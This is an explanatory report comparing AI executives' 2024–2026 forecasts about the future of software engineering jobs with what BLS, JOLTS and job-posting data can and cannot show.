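# What AI company leaders said about the future of software engineering in 2024–2025, and what hiring data show

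## What would it mean for software engineering to disappear, and how would it show in the data?

Software engineering is the work of specifying, designing, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. In the United States, software developers held about 1.7 million jobs in 2025 at a median wage of $135,980, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. AI systems that write code have spread through the occupation since late 2022. In 2024 and 2025, some heads of leading AI companies publicly predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code, or that companies would need fewer engineers. Others predicted that the job would change and demand for engineers would grow.

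Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024–2025, they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (with its parent Google) and Meta. Executives at chip makers, cloud providers and business software firms also made forecasts about engineers, but their companies mostly supply, host or buy the leading models, so their forecasts are useful mainly as a contrast.

Three product releases mark out the period:

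- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write short programs on request.
- December 2022: GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, launches a business version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and had been on sale to individuals since June.
- February 2025: Anthropic introduces Claude Code, a coding agent.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Research prototypes came earlier, but *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) dates their mainstream arrival to Claude Code. Forecasts made in 2024 were therefore about a kind of tool that most engineers had not yet used. The pandemic hiring boom was also ending just as ChatGPT appeared, which makes it hard to tell from timing alone whether AI caused later changes in hiring.

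### What engineers do besides writing code

Suppose a bank wants customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones. Someone has to decide what "freeze" covers, such as whether subscription payments still go through, and who may undo it. Someone has to design the feature, which means finding out which of the bank's systems hold the card's status and deciding what should happen if the phone loses its connection halfway. Then an engineer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, and the team tests it and deploys it (releases it to the live system). The feature then needs maintenance, possibly for decades, as phones, regulations and the bank's other software change.

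The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the job similarly. It says developers' duties include analysing users' needs, planning how the parts of a system will fit together, maintenance, testing and documentation, and that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". Its statistics have no separate category for software engineers, whom it treats as software developers who take a broad view of a project's requirements.

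Even work that consists of changing code is often very different from writing new code. The taxonomy in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes refactoring (rewriting working code to make it easier to maintain), migrating to new languages or versions, tuning performance and fixing bugs. In one of the paper's examples, moving from version 2.13 of the programming language Scala to version 3 took a year. Gu, Jain and colleagues think automation could eventually take over most routine development and leave people to decide what to build and how to balance hard trade-offs.

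Estimates of how much of the week developers spend writing code vary widely. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 and divided their work into sixteen activities. Coding new features took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and the week may not have been typical because Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites another estimate of more than 60%, which counts debugging and refactoring as coding, and attributes most of the spread to differences in how studies measure the work.

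The share of the week that engineers spend coding limits how much faster coding alone can raise their output. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, an engineer who spends 11% of the week coding would finish the same work in 89% of the time, which raises output per hour by about 12%. For an engineer who spends 60% of the week coding, the gain would be 150%. In practice, the gain could be larger because AI also helps with debugging and testing, or smaller because AI-written code needs checking. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) stressed the checking, and one said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was."

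### Four claims that often run together

Public discussion tends to slide between four statements:

1. AI writes most code.
2. AI can do most engineering tasks.
3. Firms need fewer engineers.
4. The occupation ends.

Each needs its own evidence, and none of them guarantees the next.

"AI writes most code" is a claim about the AI-written share of code, which depends on which lines are counted. If a tool generates 900 lines, and an engineer keeps 300 of them and writes another 100 by hand, AI wrote 90% of all lines written but 75% of the lines kept. The share may change again before the team merges the work into the product. It also covers only the code-writing part of an engineer's job.

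A claim that AI can do most engineering tasks is broader, but it is still about capability. A job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks (*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, 2026). Economists estimate an occupation's AI exposure, which is how much of its work current AI could do or assist. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these estimates and found that they capture whether automation is technically feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that govern whether firms adopt it. A highly exposed occupation could therefore shrink or prosper.

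Whether firms need fewer engineers depends on both how much software people want and how fast engineers can make it. The number of developers equals the total output of software divided by output per developer. If output per developer rises by 50% and customers buy 50% more software, headcount stays the same. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the economist Bessen (2026) writes that employment could still fall if demand for new and better software dried up, or if software came to need no human labour. Firms can also cut engineers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a fall in sales.

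An occupation can shrink a lot without disappearing. Computer programmers, a separate category in Bureau of Labor Statistics data, have been declining in number for decades, and the bureau's *Computer Programmers* profile projects a further 6% fall between 2024 and 2034. The bureau still expects about 5,500 openings a year over that decade, all to replace people who retire or move to other work.

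### What would count against each forecast

The forecasts sort into three types, according to what they imply for the number of engineers.

| Type of claim | What it forecasts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance claim | Software engineering shrinks to little or nothing | At the forecast date, headcount is near or above its starting level and employers are still recruiting beginners |
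| Reduction claim | Fewer engineers, without the occupation ending | At the forecast date, headcount has held steady or risen |
| Transformation claim | Engineers' tasks change while the occupation continues or grows | Engineers do much the same work as before, or headcount falls and stays down |

These tests can be hard to apply because their wording is ambiguous. "Fewer engineers" may mean fewer than today, fewer than there would have been without AI, or fewer for each product. Headcount alone can refute only the first of these forecasts. An occupation may grow by 2% a year when it would have grown by 5% without AI, so testing the second forecast requires a comparison with similar workers whom AI affected less. "Little or nothing" is also vague. If the number of engineers fell by half, many people would be badly hurt, but the fall would show that the occupation had shrunk, without proving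 that it was disappearing.

The claim that software engineering will be transformed rather than disappear has two parts: engineers' tasks will change, and the occupation will keep its size. Evidence for one part can be mistaken for evidence of both. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They found that 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and that their work shifted towards directing, checking and correcting what AI produced. This is decent evidence that tasks changed, although it rests on engineers' own impressions. It has almost no bearing on whether the occupation kept its size, because the survey was open only to working engineers who already used AI assistants, which excluded anyone who had lost their job.

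A forecast can be proven wrong if it names both a quantity and a deadline. If it says only that AI will "eventually" replace engineers, hiring data can't disprove it, because the replacement could still happen later. Nor can present headcounts confirm a forecast that engineers will "always" be needed.

### What the labour measures capture and miss

Job postings are the quickest measure but the furthest from actual employment. The series commentators cite most is *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), which FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes using data from the job site Indeed. The index sets the number of advertised jobs on 1 February 2020 at 100. A reading of 72, roughly where it stood on 1 May 2026, means 28% fewer advertisements than on 1 February 2020, but that doesn't mean employers have 28% fewer engineers or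 made 28% fewer hires. One advertisement may cover several jobs, or none if the employer is only collecting CVs, and companies can fill posts through referrals without advertising. Indeed adjusts for the seasons using patterns from 2017 to 2019, and it revised the whole history when it changed its method in December 2022, so figures in older articles may not match the current series.

Official statistics define an opening more strictly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (JOLTS) produces monthly estimates from a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. MyPivots' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey JOLTS* restates the three conditions an opening must meet: a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. JOLTS lists breakdowns by industry, region and ownership, but not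 by occupation. No single industry comes close to representing software engineers, since software publishers employed only 10% of US developers in 2025 and finance and insurance employed slightly more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts job openings as a stock, on the last business day of the month, and hires and separations as flows, over the whole month. Monthly hires can be added up to an annual total. Monthly openings can't, because a vacancy that stays open from January through March is counted three times, and one that opens on the 3rd of a month and is filled on the 20th is never counted.

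A hire is a person starting a job, and a separation is a person leaving one through quitting, a layoff, retirement or another cause. Headcount, the number of people employed at one time, changes by hires minus separations. Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers loses 150 in a year and hires 150. The next year, engineers are nervous about the job market, so only 80 leave and the company hires 80. Headcount has not changed, but hiring has fallen by nearly half, which matters a great deal to a graduate looking for a first job. A company can also steadily shrink its engineering staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

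Headcount is the most direct measure of whether software engineering jobs are disappearing or declining, but it changes slowly and doesn't show the mix of experience. The total can rise while the number of beginners falls, if the number of experienced staff grows enough. Estimates of the total also vary widely. Bessen puts the number of US software developers at 2.5 million in February 2026, against the bureau's 1.7 million for 2025. That gap is too large to be plausibly explained by one year's growth and probably reflects different surveys. Changes in headcount are therefore safe to measure only within a single series.

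Pay can show weaker demand that headcount doesn't show, for instance when engineers keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. But median pay can also mislead, because it can rise when lower-paid engineers leave. In a team of five who earn $80,000, $90,000, $120,000, $150,000 and $180,000, the median is $120,000. If the two lowest-paid members leave and are not replaced, the median rises to $150,000, though nobody got a raise and the team is 40% smaller.

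### Developers and programmers

In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a Washington Post finding that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. The number had fallen by about half from its peak of more than 700,000 during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s. This decline does not by itself show that software engineering is disappearing, because most people whom a layperson would call software engineers are counted not as programmers but as software developers, a much larger category.

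US agencies classify occupations by the work people perform and keep categories stable where they can so that figures remain comparable over time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*, which sets out the principles of the Standard Occupational Classification. They therefore classify developers and programmers separately. Developers analyse needs and design systems. According to the *Computer Programmers* page of O*NET OnLine, a government reference on occupations, programmers "work from specifications drawn up by software and web developers or other individuals". That split suited a time when one person designed a program and another coded it, but in many companies the same person now does both.

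Under the classification's guidelines, a job that spans two categories is assigned to the one requiring more skill, which here is presumably developer. So when an employer widens a programmer's job to include design, the programmer count can fall by one and the developer count rise by one, even though the same person is still employed. Job titles are a poor guide to the boundary, since the O*NET list of titles for programmers includes "Java Developer". The count also depends on the survey. The Washington Post's count came from the Current Population Survey, a survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile, based mainly on a survey of employers, lists only 121,200 programmers in 2024.

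The bureau's figures show about fourteen developers for every programmer, so if every programming job vanished, the two occupations together would shrink by less than 7%. The decline in programming jobs is still informative, because programmers do the part of the work that AI handles most readily, and the bureau gives automation as one reason for the fall it projects. It also expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers, which would appear in the statistics as fewer programmers and more developers.

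Federal agencies plan to adopt a revised occupational classification from 2028, with the final structure due in 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* page. If the revision changes how developers are separated from programmers, anyone checking a forecast that runs to the end of the decade will first have to match the old categories to the new ones.

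## What did the heads of AI companies say in 2024 and 2025?

In 2025, five leaders of frontier AI companies made forecasts about software engineers: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Bret Taylor, chairman of OpenAI; and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet. All five expected AI to take over a growing part of coding. They differed on how many engineers would still have jobs, or declined to guess, and none gave a date by which the occupation would end.

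### Zuckerberg in January 2025: AI as a "mid-level engineer"

In January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer. Mid-level engineers can usually take a defined feature from design to working code without close supervision, so he was forecasting much more than code autocomplete.

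In Speak AI's *#2255*, an unedited machine transcript of the episode, Zuckerberg went on to say that such a system would be very expensive to run at first but then get cheaper. He said that over time, AI engineers "instead of people engineers" would build a lot of the code in Meta's apps. He immediately added that he thought this would "augment the people working on it" and free them to be more creative. The second remark suggests that the people would stay, although the first sounds like an announcement of redundancies when quoted alone.

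When Rogan then asked about job losses, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know, but guessed that AI would lead to more creative jobs. He compared it to farming, which once occupied the vast majority of people and now occupies about 2%, leaving the rest free to do other things. The comparison is reassuring for workers as a whole but much less so for engineers, because farming employment shrank to a small fraction of its former size while farms still produced enough food for everyone.

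Later that month, Zuckerberg was more cautious on Meta's quarterly earnings call. In his opening remarks, he expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an AI agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025), which is a weaker claim than saying that one would be at work. When an analyst asked about the year's plans, he said he did not expect to see in 2025 an AI engineer that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development", and thought the year would prepare for "a much more dramatic change" from 2026 (Meta, 2025). He also doubted that Meta would sell the system to others any time soon, because its purpose was to speed up the company's own research and development.

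Zuckerberg did not tell Rogan or the investors how many engineers Meta would need. On the same investor call where he predicted an AI engineer, Meta said employee pay would be its second-largest source of expense growth in 2025 because it was adding technical staff in priority areas.

Zuckerberg made another forecast about code in an interview a few months later. According to the full title of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, AI will write most of Meta's code in 18 months. In June, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang described him as saying that AI would very soon generate almost all the code for Llama, Meta's family of language models, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). One version covers the whole company and the other a single project, so it would be unwise to judge his accuracy by either. Both are about how much of the code AI writes rather than the number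 of engineers.

### Amodei in March 2025: 90% of the code

Amodei made the most quoted forecast of the period at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in the second week of March 2025. Its president, Michael Froman, had asked him whether AI would let people do more than before or leave everyone on the sofa collecting a universal basic income, a regular payment to all citizens whether or not they work. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two that would depend partly on policy. He then turned to programming, where he thought AI was making the most progress. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, his forecast has four parts:

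- In three to six months, which means between June and September 2025, AI would be writing 90% of the code.
- In twelve months, or by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.
- Programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure.
- Eventually, AI would take over those tasks as well.

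He was fairly confident about the 90% ("I think we'll be there") and less so about AI writing all code ("may"). He did not say whose code he meant, so the forecast is hard to score despite its precise figure. He could have meant Anthropic's code, code at companies that use AI heavily, or all the code in the world.

The first three parts do not imply that engineers will lose their jobs. Amodei said that as long as there were parts of the work that AI did badly, AI would make human programmers more productive. He mentioned comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by focusing on what they do relatively best, even if someone else is better at everything. For engineers, that would mean leaving the coding to AI and focusing on design and security. Because coding takes up only part of an engineer's week, even an AI that wrote every line would leave engineers with other work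 to do.

In the fourth part, Amodei said that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems," and that AI would then be able to do everything that humans can, in every industry. He gave no date for this, but earlier in the conversation he had forecast, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that within two to four years AI would be able to do basically any work that people do remotely on a computer. Most software engineering can be done remotely, so the two passages suggest that AI could do all of an engineer's tasks by about 2029, though Amodei did not connect them. His 70–80% confidence applies to the forecast about remote work, not to the 90% figure for code.

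Even this forecast is about what AI can do. Froman asked whether this meant everyone would be useless. Amodei replied that society would have to think differently about usefulness, and pointed to chess, where human champions are celebrities almost thirty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. Chess is a good example of people valuing an activity that machines do better, but it is a weaker guide to employment because very few people make a living playing it.

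News reports tended to shift the emphasis from code to jobs. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) introduced Amodei's forecast as one that "could kill thousands of jobs in software development". The article later reported that programmers would still set conditions and goals, but someone who read only the first paragraph would think Amodei had made a prediction about employment, which he had not.

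### Altman in March 2025: more from each engineer, then perhaps fewer engineers

That month, Altman gave an interview to Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. Thompson told him that Amodei and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had both forecast that 99% of code writing would be automated by about the end of the year. Amodei had in fact predicted 90%, by an earlier date.

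In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman estimated that AI was already writing more than half the code at many companies. He expected the big change to come from coding agents, which he said "no one's doing for real yet". He thought the models weren't good enough yet but soon would be.

Thompson then asked whether OpenAI, which had many vacancies, should still be hiring software engineers. Altman said his basic assumption was that "each software engineer will just do much, much more for a while", and that then, at some point, "maybe we do need less software engineers." This is the most direct claim by any of the five leaders that fewer engineers will be needed, but it is heavily hedged. "For a while" and "at some point" could mean two years or twenty. "We" could mean OpenAI, since the question was about its hiring, or society. Thompson disagreed about OpenAI's immediate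 needs and told Altman that it should hire more engineers because it needed to move faster.

Altman also gave career advice for Thompson's daughter, who was about to finish high school. He said that when he was her age, the obvious thing to do was to get really good at coding, and that the new equivalent was to get really good at using AI tools. He evidently expected coding to stop being the obvious skill to learn, but that could happen whether the number of employed software engineers rises, falls or stays the same.

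### May and June 2025: Amodei's warning and Google's hiring plans

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. When Chang asked Pichai about this warning at a Bloomberg conference in early June, she left out "entry-level" and said 50% of white-collar jobs.

Leaving out "entry-level" makes a large difference. In a team of twenty engineers with four beginners, losing half the entry-level jobs would mean losing two people, while losing half of all jobs would mean losing ten. Amodei's warning is easier to check than most because it gives a number and a deadline. But it was about office work in general, so junior engineers could do better or worse even if half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared.

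Pichai took the concern seriously and talked about retraining and new social safety nets. He was sceptical of specific numbers because similar predictions about automation over the previous twenty years had not "quite played out that way".

Chang had already asked Pichai whether Alphabet, which then had more than 180,000 employees, would end up with half as many, given how much code AI was writing. Pichai expected to "grow from our current engineering base even into next year". According to The Singju Post, he reasoned that AI would take over mundane work and make engineers much more productive. The company would then attempt more products and need more people to build them, "at least in the near term". Asked about the long term, he called it "a bit pointless to think that far ahead".

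Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CEO Expects to Keep Hiring Engineers as AI Advances* (2025) also reported that the plan would last at least into 2026, and that Google had made several rounds of layoffs in recent years. Pichai's promise is therefore best read as being about the total number of engineers, which could grow even if some lost their jobs.

In another interview that month, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), Pichai said that about 30% of Google's code used AI-generated suggestions, but that Google estimated AI had raised its engineering velocity, the speed at which its engineers get work done, by only 10%. He stressed that the two measures were different and called velocity the more important one. None of the other four leaders distinguished the AI-written share of code from productivity as clearly.

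A 10% gain is also small enough to be consistent with the hiring plan. With that gain, 1,000 engineers can do the work that 1,100 used to do. If Google had 1,000 engineers and wanted 15% more work done, it would still have to hire about 45 more. With a much larger gain, it could need fewer engineers than before. Fridman said he felt about five times as productive in his own programming and expected Google's figure to rise. Pichai agreed that coding agents would bring the next big improvement, but thought an engineer who became twice as productive would simply create more.

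However, his forecast covered only Google, and only for about eighteen months. The company could easily add engineers while the occupation shrank elsewhere.

In the same year, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, predicted AI systems at the level of junior engineers within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025). He was speaking at a conference run by Sequoia, an investment firm. His forecast was more cautious than Zuckerberg's prediction of a mid-level AI engineer in 2025. Google also planned to hire more engineers, so its leadership evidently saw no contradiction between the forecast and the hiring plans.

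### Altman and Taylor from July to October 2025

On 22 July 2025, Altman spoke to bankers at a Federal Reserve conference. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) contains his most optimistic remarks about programmers. He also warned that "no one knows what happens next" and that confident predictions about the economy deserve little trust. He expected entire classes of jobs, such as customer support, to disappear and new ones to appear. He thought AI already handled customer support better than people.

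He gave programmers as an example of the opposite. He said they were ten times more productive than before and that their salaries in Silicon Valley were rising extremely rapidly. He thought the world wanted a hundred times more software, "maybe a thousand times more". He said each programmer might write ten times as much and earn three times as much, and both programmers and customers would be happy.

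If the world bought a hundred times more software and each programmer produced ten times more, it would need ten times as many programmers. Altman did not draw this conclusion, and another figure from the same talk supports the opposite one. He suggested that an application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030, a millionfold fall in price. If customers then bought a thousand times more software, they would spend only a thousandth of what they spent before, leaving very little money to pay programmers. Altman offered both figures as casual illustrations, qualified with "maybe". They are good evidence that he expected demand to surge, but a poor basis for forecasting employment.

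In August, Altman repeated on a podcast that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*). He was talking about jobs in general, not engineers specifically.

Taylor spoke more personally that month on the podcast ACQ2, in the 18 August episode *How is AI Different Than Other Technology Waves?* (Acquired, 2025). He had helped create Google Maps, and was chairing OpenAI and running Sierra, an AI company he had co-founded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted him in *OpenAI’s chairman says ChatGPT is ‘obviating’ his own job* as saying that the thing he identified with, being a computer programmer, was "being obviated by this technology", or made unnecessary. But Taylor also compared AI tools to an "Iron Man suit" that made each person far more capable, and predicted an uncomfortable transition for people whose sense of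 worth depended on their old work.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Taylor also wondered whether programmers would go the way of the original "computers", the people who did calculations by hand before electronic machines replaced them. That occupation disappeared completely, so this is the bleakest comparison any of the five leaders drew. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased this speculation rather than quoting it. In the direct quotations, Taylor spoke about identity and productivity and did not forecast how many people would build software.

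By September, Altman was openly uncertain whether there would be more or fewer programming jobs in another five or ten years. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him who would lose their jobs to AI, he was confident that many customer support workers would and that nurses would be largely unaffected, because patients want human contact. He was "way less certain" about programmers. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, he says that programmers were producing more code and earning more than ever, because the world had wanted far more software than it had the capacity to create. He called this a "demand overhang".

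An overhang is a backlog, which supports hiring only until engineers clear it. If people keep wanting more software as it gets cheaper, demand could support hiring for much longer. Altman's July and September remarks are compatible if he was sure about the backlog but unsure what would follow it.

In October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how long it would be before AI ran 85% of a significant division of OpenAI. Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). They were discussing how AI might run a company, and Altman did not say how many people the division would employ or whether it would be an engineering one.

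### Forecasts from outside the frontier AI companies

Executives at other technology companies disagreed just as widely. In February 2024, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, recommended biology, education, manufacturing or farming as careers for the next generation, according to Windows Central. The same article quotes Matt Garman, who runs the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, as saying in 2024 that it was "possible that most developers are not coding" in 24 months "or some amount of time" that he could not predict exactly. Garman was describing a change in developers' work, and his wording assumes that there will still be developers. Windows Central nevertheless grouped Huang, Garman and Zuckerberg together as sharing one opinion of software engineering as a career, although Zuckerberg had told Rogan that AI would augment engineers. At the SXSW festival in March 2025, in the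 same week that Amodei spoke, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna rejected both Amodei's timetable and his conclusion. Krishna estimated that AI could write 20–30% of code, and argued that the most productive companies gain market share, which lets them offer more products and gain still more. Fore reported this accurately, but the headline counted IBM among the companies warning that AI was coming for developers' jobs.

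### How many leaders predicted that the occupation would disappear?

None of the five leaders said that software engineering jobs would disappear. Amodei came closest with his remark about the islands. It can reasonably be read as a claim that the jobs would disappear, because employers would have little reason to keep engineers if AI could do everything they do at a lower price. But he did not say this explicitly, and he attached no date to the remark.

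Of the five, only Altman said directly that there might be less need for engineers, and he qualified it with "maybe". Pichai was the only one to commit to a larger engineering staff, and he spoke only for his own company. Zuckerberg and Taylor are harder to place in the transformation category than Pichai, because they described how the work would change but didn't forecast how many people would do it.

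The table classifies each statement about engineers, along with Amodei's broader warning from May. "Capability only" marks forecasts that cover what AI will be able to do, or how much code it will write, but not what will happen to workers.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Forecast | Time horizon and hedges | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Huang, quoted in Windows Central | Young people should consider other fields, such as biology or farming | None given | Reduction, by implication |
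| 2024 | Garman, quoted in Windows Central | Most developers stop coding | 24 months "or some amount of time"; "possible" | Transformation |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, Joe Rogan's podcast | AI works as a mid-level engineer and later builds much of Meta's code | "Probably" 2025; too early to know about jobs | Transformation |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta earnings call | A mid-level AI engineer becomes possible to build | 2025, with bigger changes from 2026 | Capability only |
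| March 2025 | Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all; programmers specify and design | 3–6 months, then 12 months ("may") | Transformation |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | AI can do everything that humans can | "Eventually" | Disappearance, by implication only |
| March 2025 | Krishna, SXSW | AI writes 20–30% of code and productive companies grow | None given | Transformation |
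| March 2025 | Altman, Stratechery | Each engineer does much more, then fewer may be needed | "For a while", "at some point", "maybe" | Transformation, then reduction |
| First half of 2025 | Zuckerberg, Dwarkesh Podcast | AI writes most of Meta's code | 18 months | Capability only |
| 2025 | Dean, Sequoia Capital conference | AI reaches the level of a junior engineer | Within a year | Capability only |
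| May 2025 | Amodei, public warning | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go | "Could"; five years | Reduction, for office work in general |
| June 2025 | Pichai, Bloomberg conference and Lex Fridman Podcast | Google employs more engineers | Into 2026; long term unpredictable | Transformation |
| July 2025 | Altman, Federal Reserve | The world wants 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more software, and programmers earn more | No date; "no one knows what happens next" | Transformation |
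| August 2025 | Taylor, ACQ2 podcast | AI obviates the programmer's old role and makes individuals more capable | None given | Transformation |
| September 2025 | Altman, Tucker Carlson interview | Demand is very strong now; later there may be more jobs or fewer | Uncertain over 5–10 years | Transformation now, no forecast for later |

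## Did their message change, and why?

By late May 2026, journalists were saying that AI leaders had stopped predicting the end of jobs and begun predicting that jobs would change. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that both chief executives had admitted they had been wrong about office work, just as their companies were preparing to go public.

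No leader of a frontier AI company said outright in 2025 that software engineering would disappear, so none had such a forecast to withdraw. Altman became more optimistic about jobs in general, but he had been optimistic about programmers since mid-2025. Amodei made his forecast for engineers harsher in early 2026, and although he used softer wording in May, he did not replace that forecast.

### Altman: a change about office jobs, not about engineers

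In 2025, Altman said both that OpenAI might one day need fewer engineers and that the world wanted vastly more software. He repeated both views at a developer event in January 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, quotes him as saying that "what it means to be an engineer is going to super change", with engineers spending far less time typing and debugging code. Altman argued that demand would rise for people who can tell computers what to do, a group that could extend well beyond professional engineers to include, for example, an accountant who builds her own tools. He also said OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it could do much more with fewer people.

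Altman's claims about AI's abilities stayed just as strong. In February, he said AI would soon do a chief executive's job better than "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*). But he already doubted that AI had caused some of the job cuts attributed to it. That month, Fortune (2026) covered his remarks on "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Some time before late May, he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*).

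His best-known retraction came on 26 May, in an interview with the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The Star's *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying he was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

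Altman did change his mind, but about how quickly AI would affect entry-level office work in general. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reported that he still expected some categories of work, including customer support, to largely disappear, as he had in July 2025.

Altman explained that he had underestimated how much people care about dealing with other people. He had let AI answer his Slack messages and emails, then gone back to answering some himself. According to CommBank (2026), the bank's own account of the event, he also thought people would be needed to decide what AI should aim for. The first reason has little bearing on software engineers, because they rarely meet their users. The second is more relevant, because deciding what to build is part of an engineer's job, though customers and managers can also do it.

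Altman also defended having warned early. He said people had told him he could have spared the world a lot of "fear mongering", but he had seen a real risk that was worth discussing, "and it still may" happen. This is a fair defence, because a warning that something might happen isn't refuted if it doesn't. But Altman had also expected a visible effect by 2026, and he accepted that he was wrong about that.

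He went further over the summer. Around 1 June, he told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most were "also the ones hiring the most", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. That could easily be true without AI causing the hiring, since fast-growing companies tend both to buy new tools and to recruit. By August, he was "pretty sure" that AI had so far created more jobs than it had removed, which he said he had not expected (The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*). This claim is about the whole economy. If AI removed 100,000 support jobs and created 150,000 jobs building data centres, the claim would be true whatever happened to engineers.

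The larger change in Altman's thinking seems to have come years earlier. The economist Noah Smith recalls in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* that Altman warned in 2014 of "a new idle class" and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. But by 2024, Altman wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Smith calls the 2026 shift more evolution than revolution.

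### Amodei: a harsher forecast, then softer wording

In March 2025, Amodei had given dates only for AI writing code, not for the rest of an engineer's work. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he gave a date for the rest too. According to the Forum's transcript, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, which meant between July 2026 and January 2027. He hedged heavily, saying "I don't know" as well as "might". His evidence was that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves, but they still did other engineering work, which he described as editing the model's code and doing "the things around it".

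The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked whether he still expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He said he had "about the same view" and could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior staff, and later fewer intermediate staff. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions already made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring.

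In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his coding forecasts. He set out a series of milestones, from weakest to strongest:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

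He said that even the fourth milestone would not put engineers out of work, because they could take on new, higher-level tasks such as managing AI. But he also said he thought the fifth, a 90% fall in demand for software engineers, would happen, though he gave no date. A fall that large would leave about 170,000 of the 1.7 million US software developer jobs. His forecast is the strongest that any of the five leaders had made about the number of engineers, and it is close to a claim that the job will disappear.

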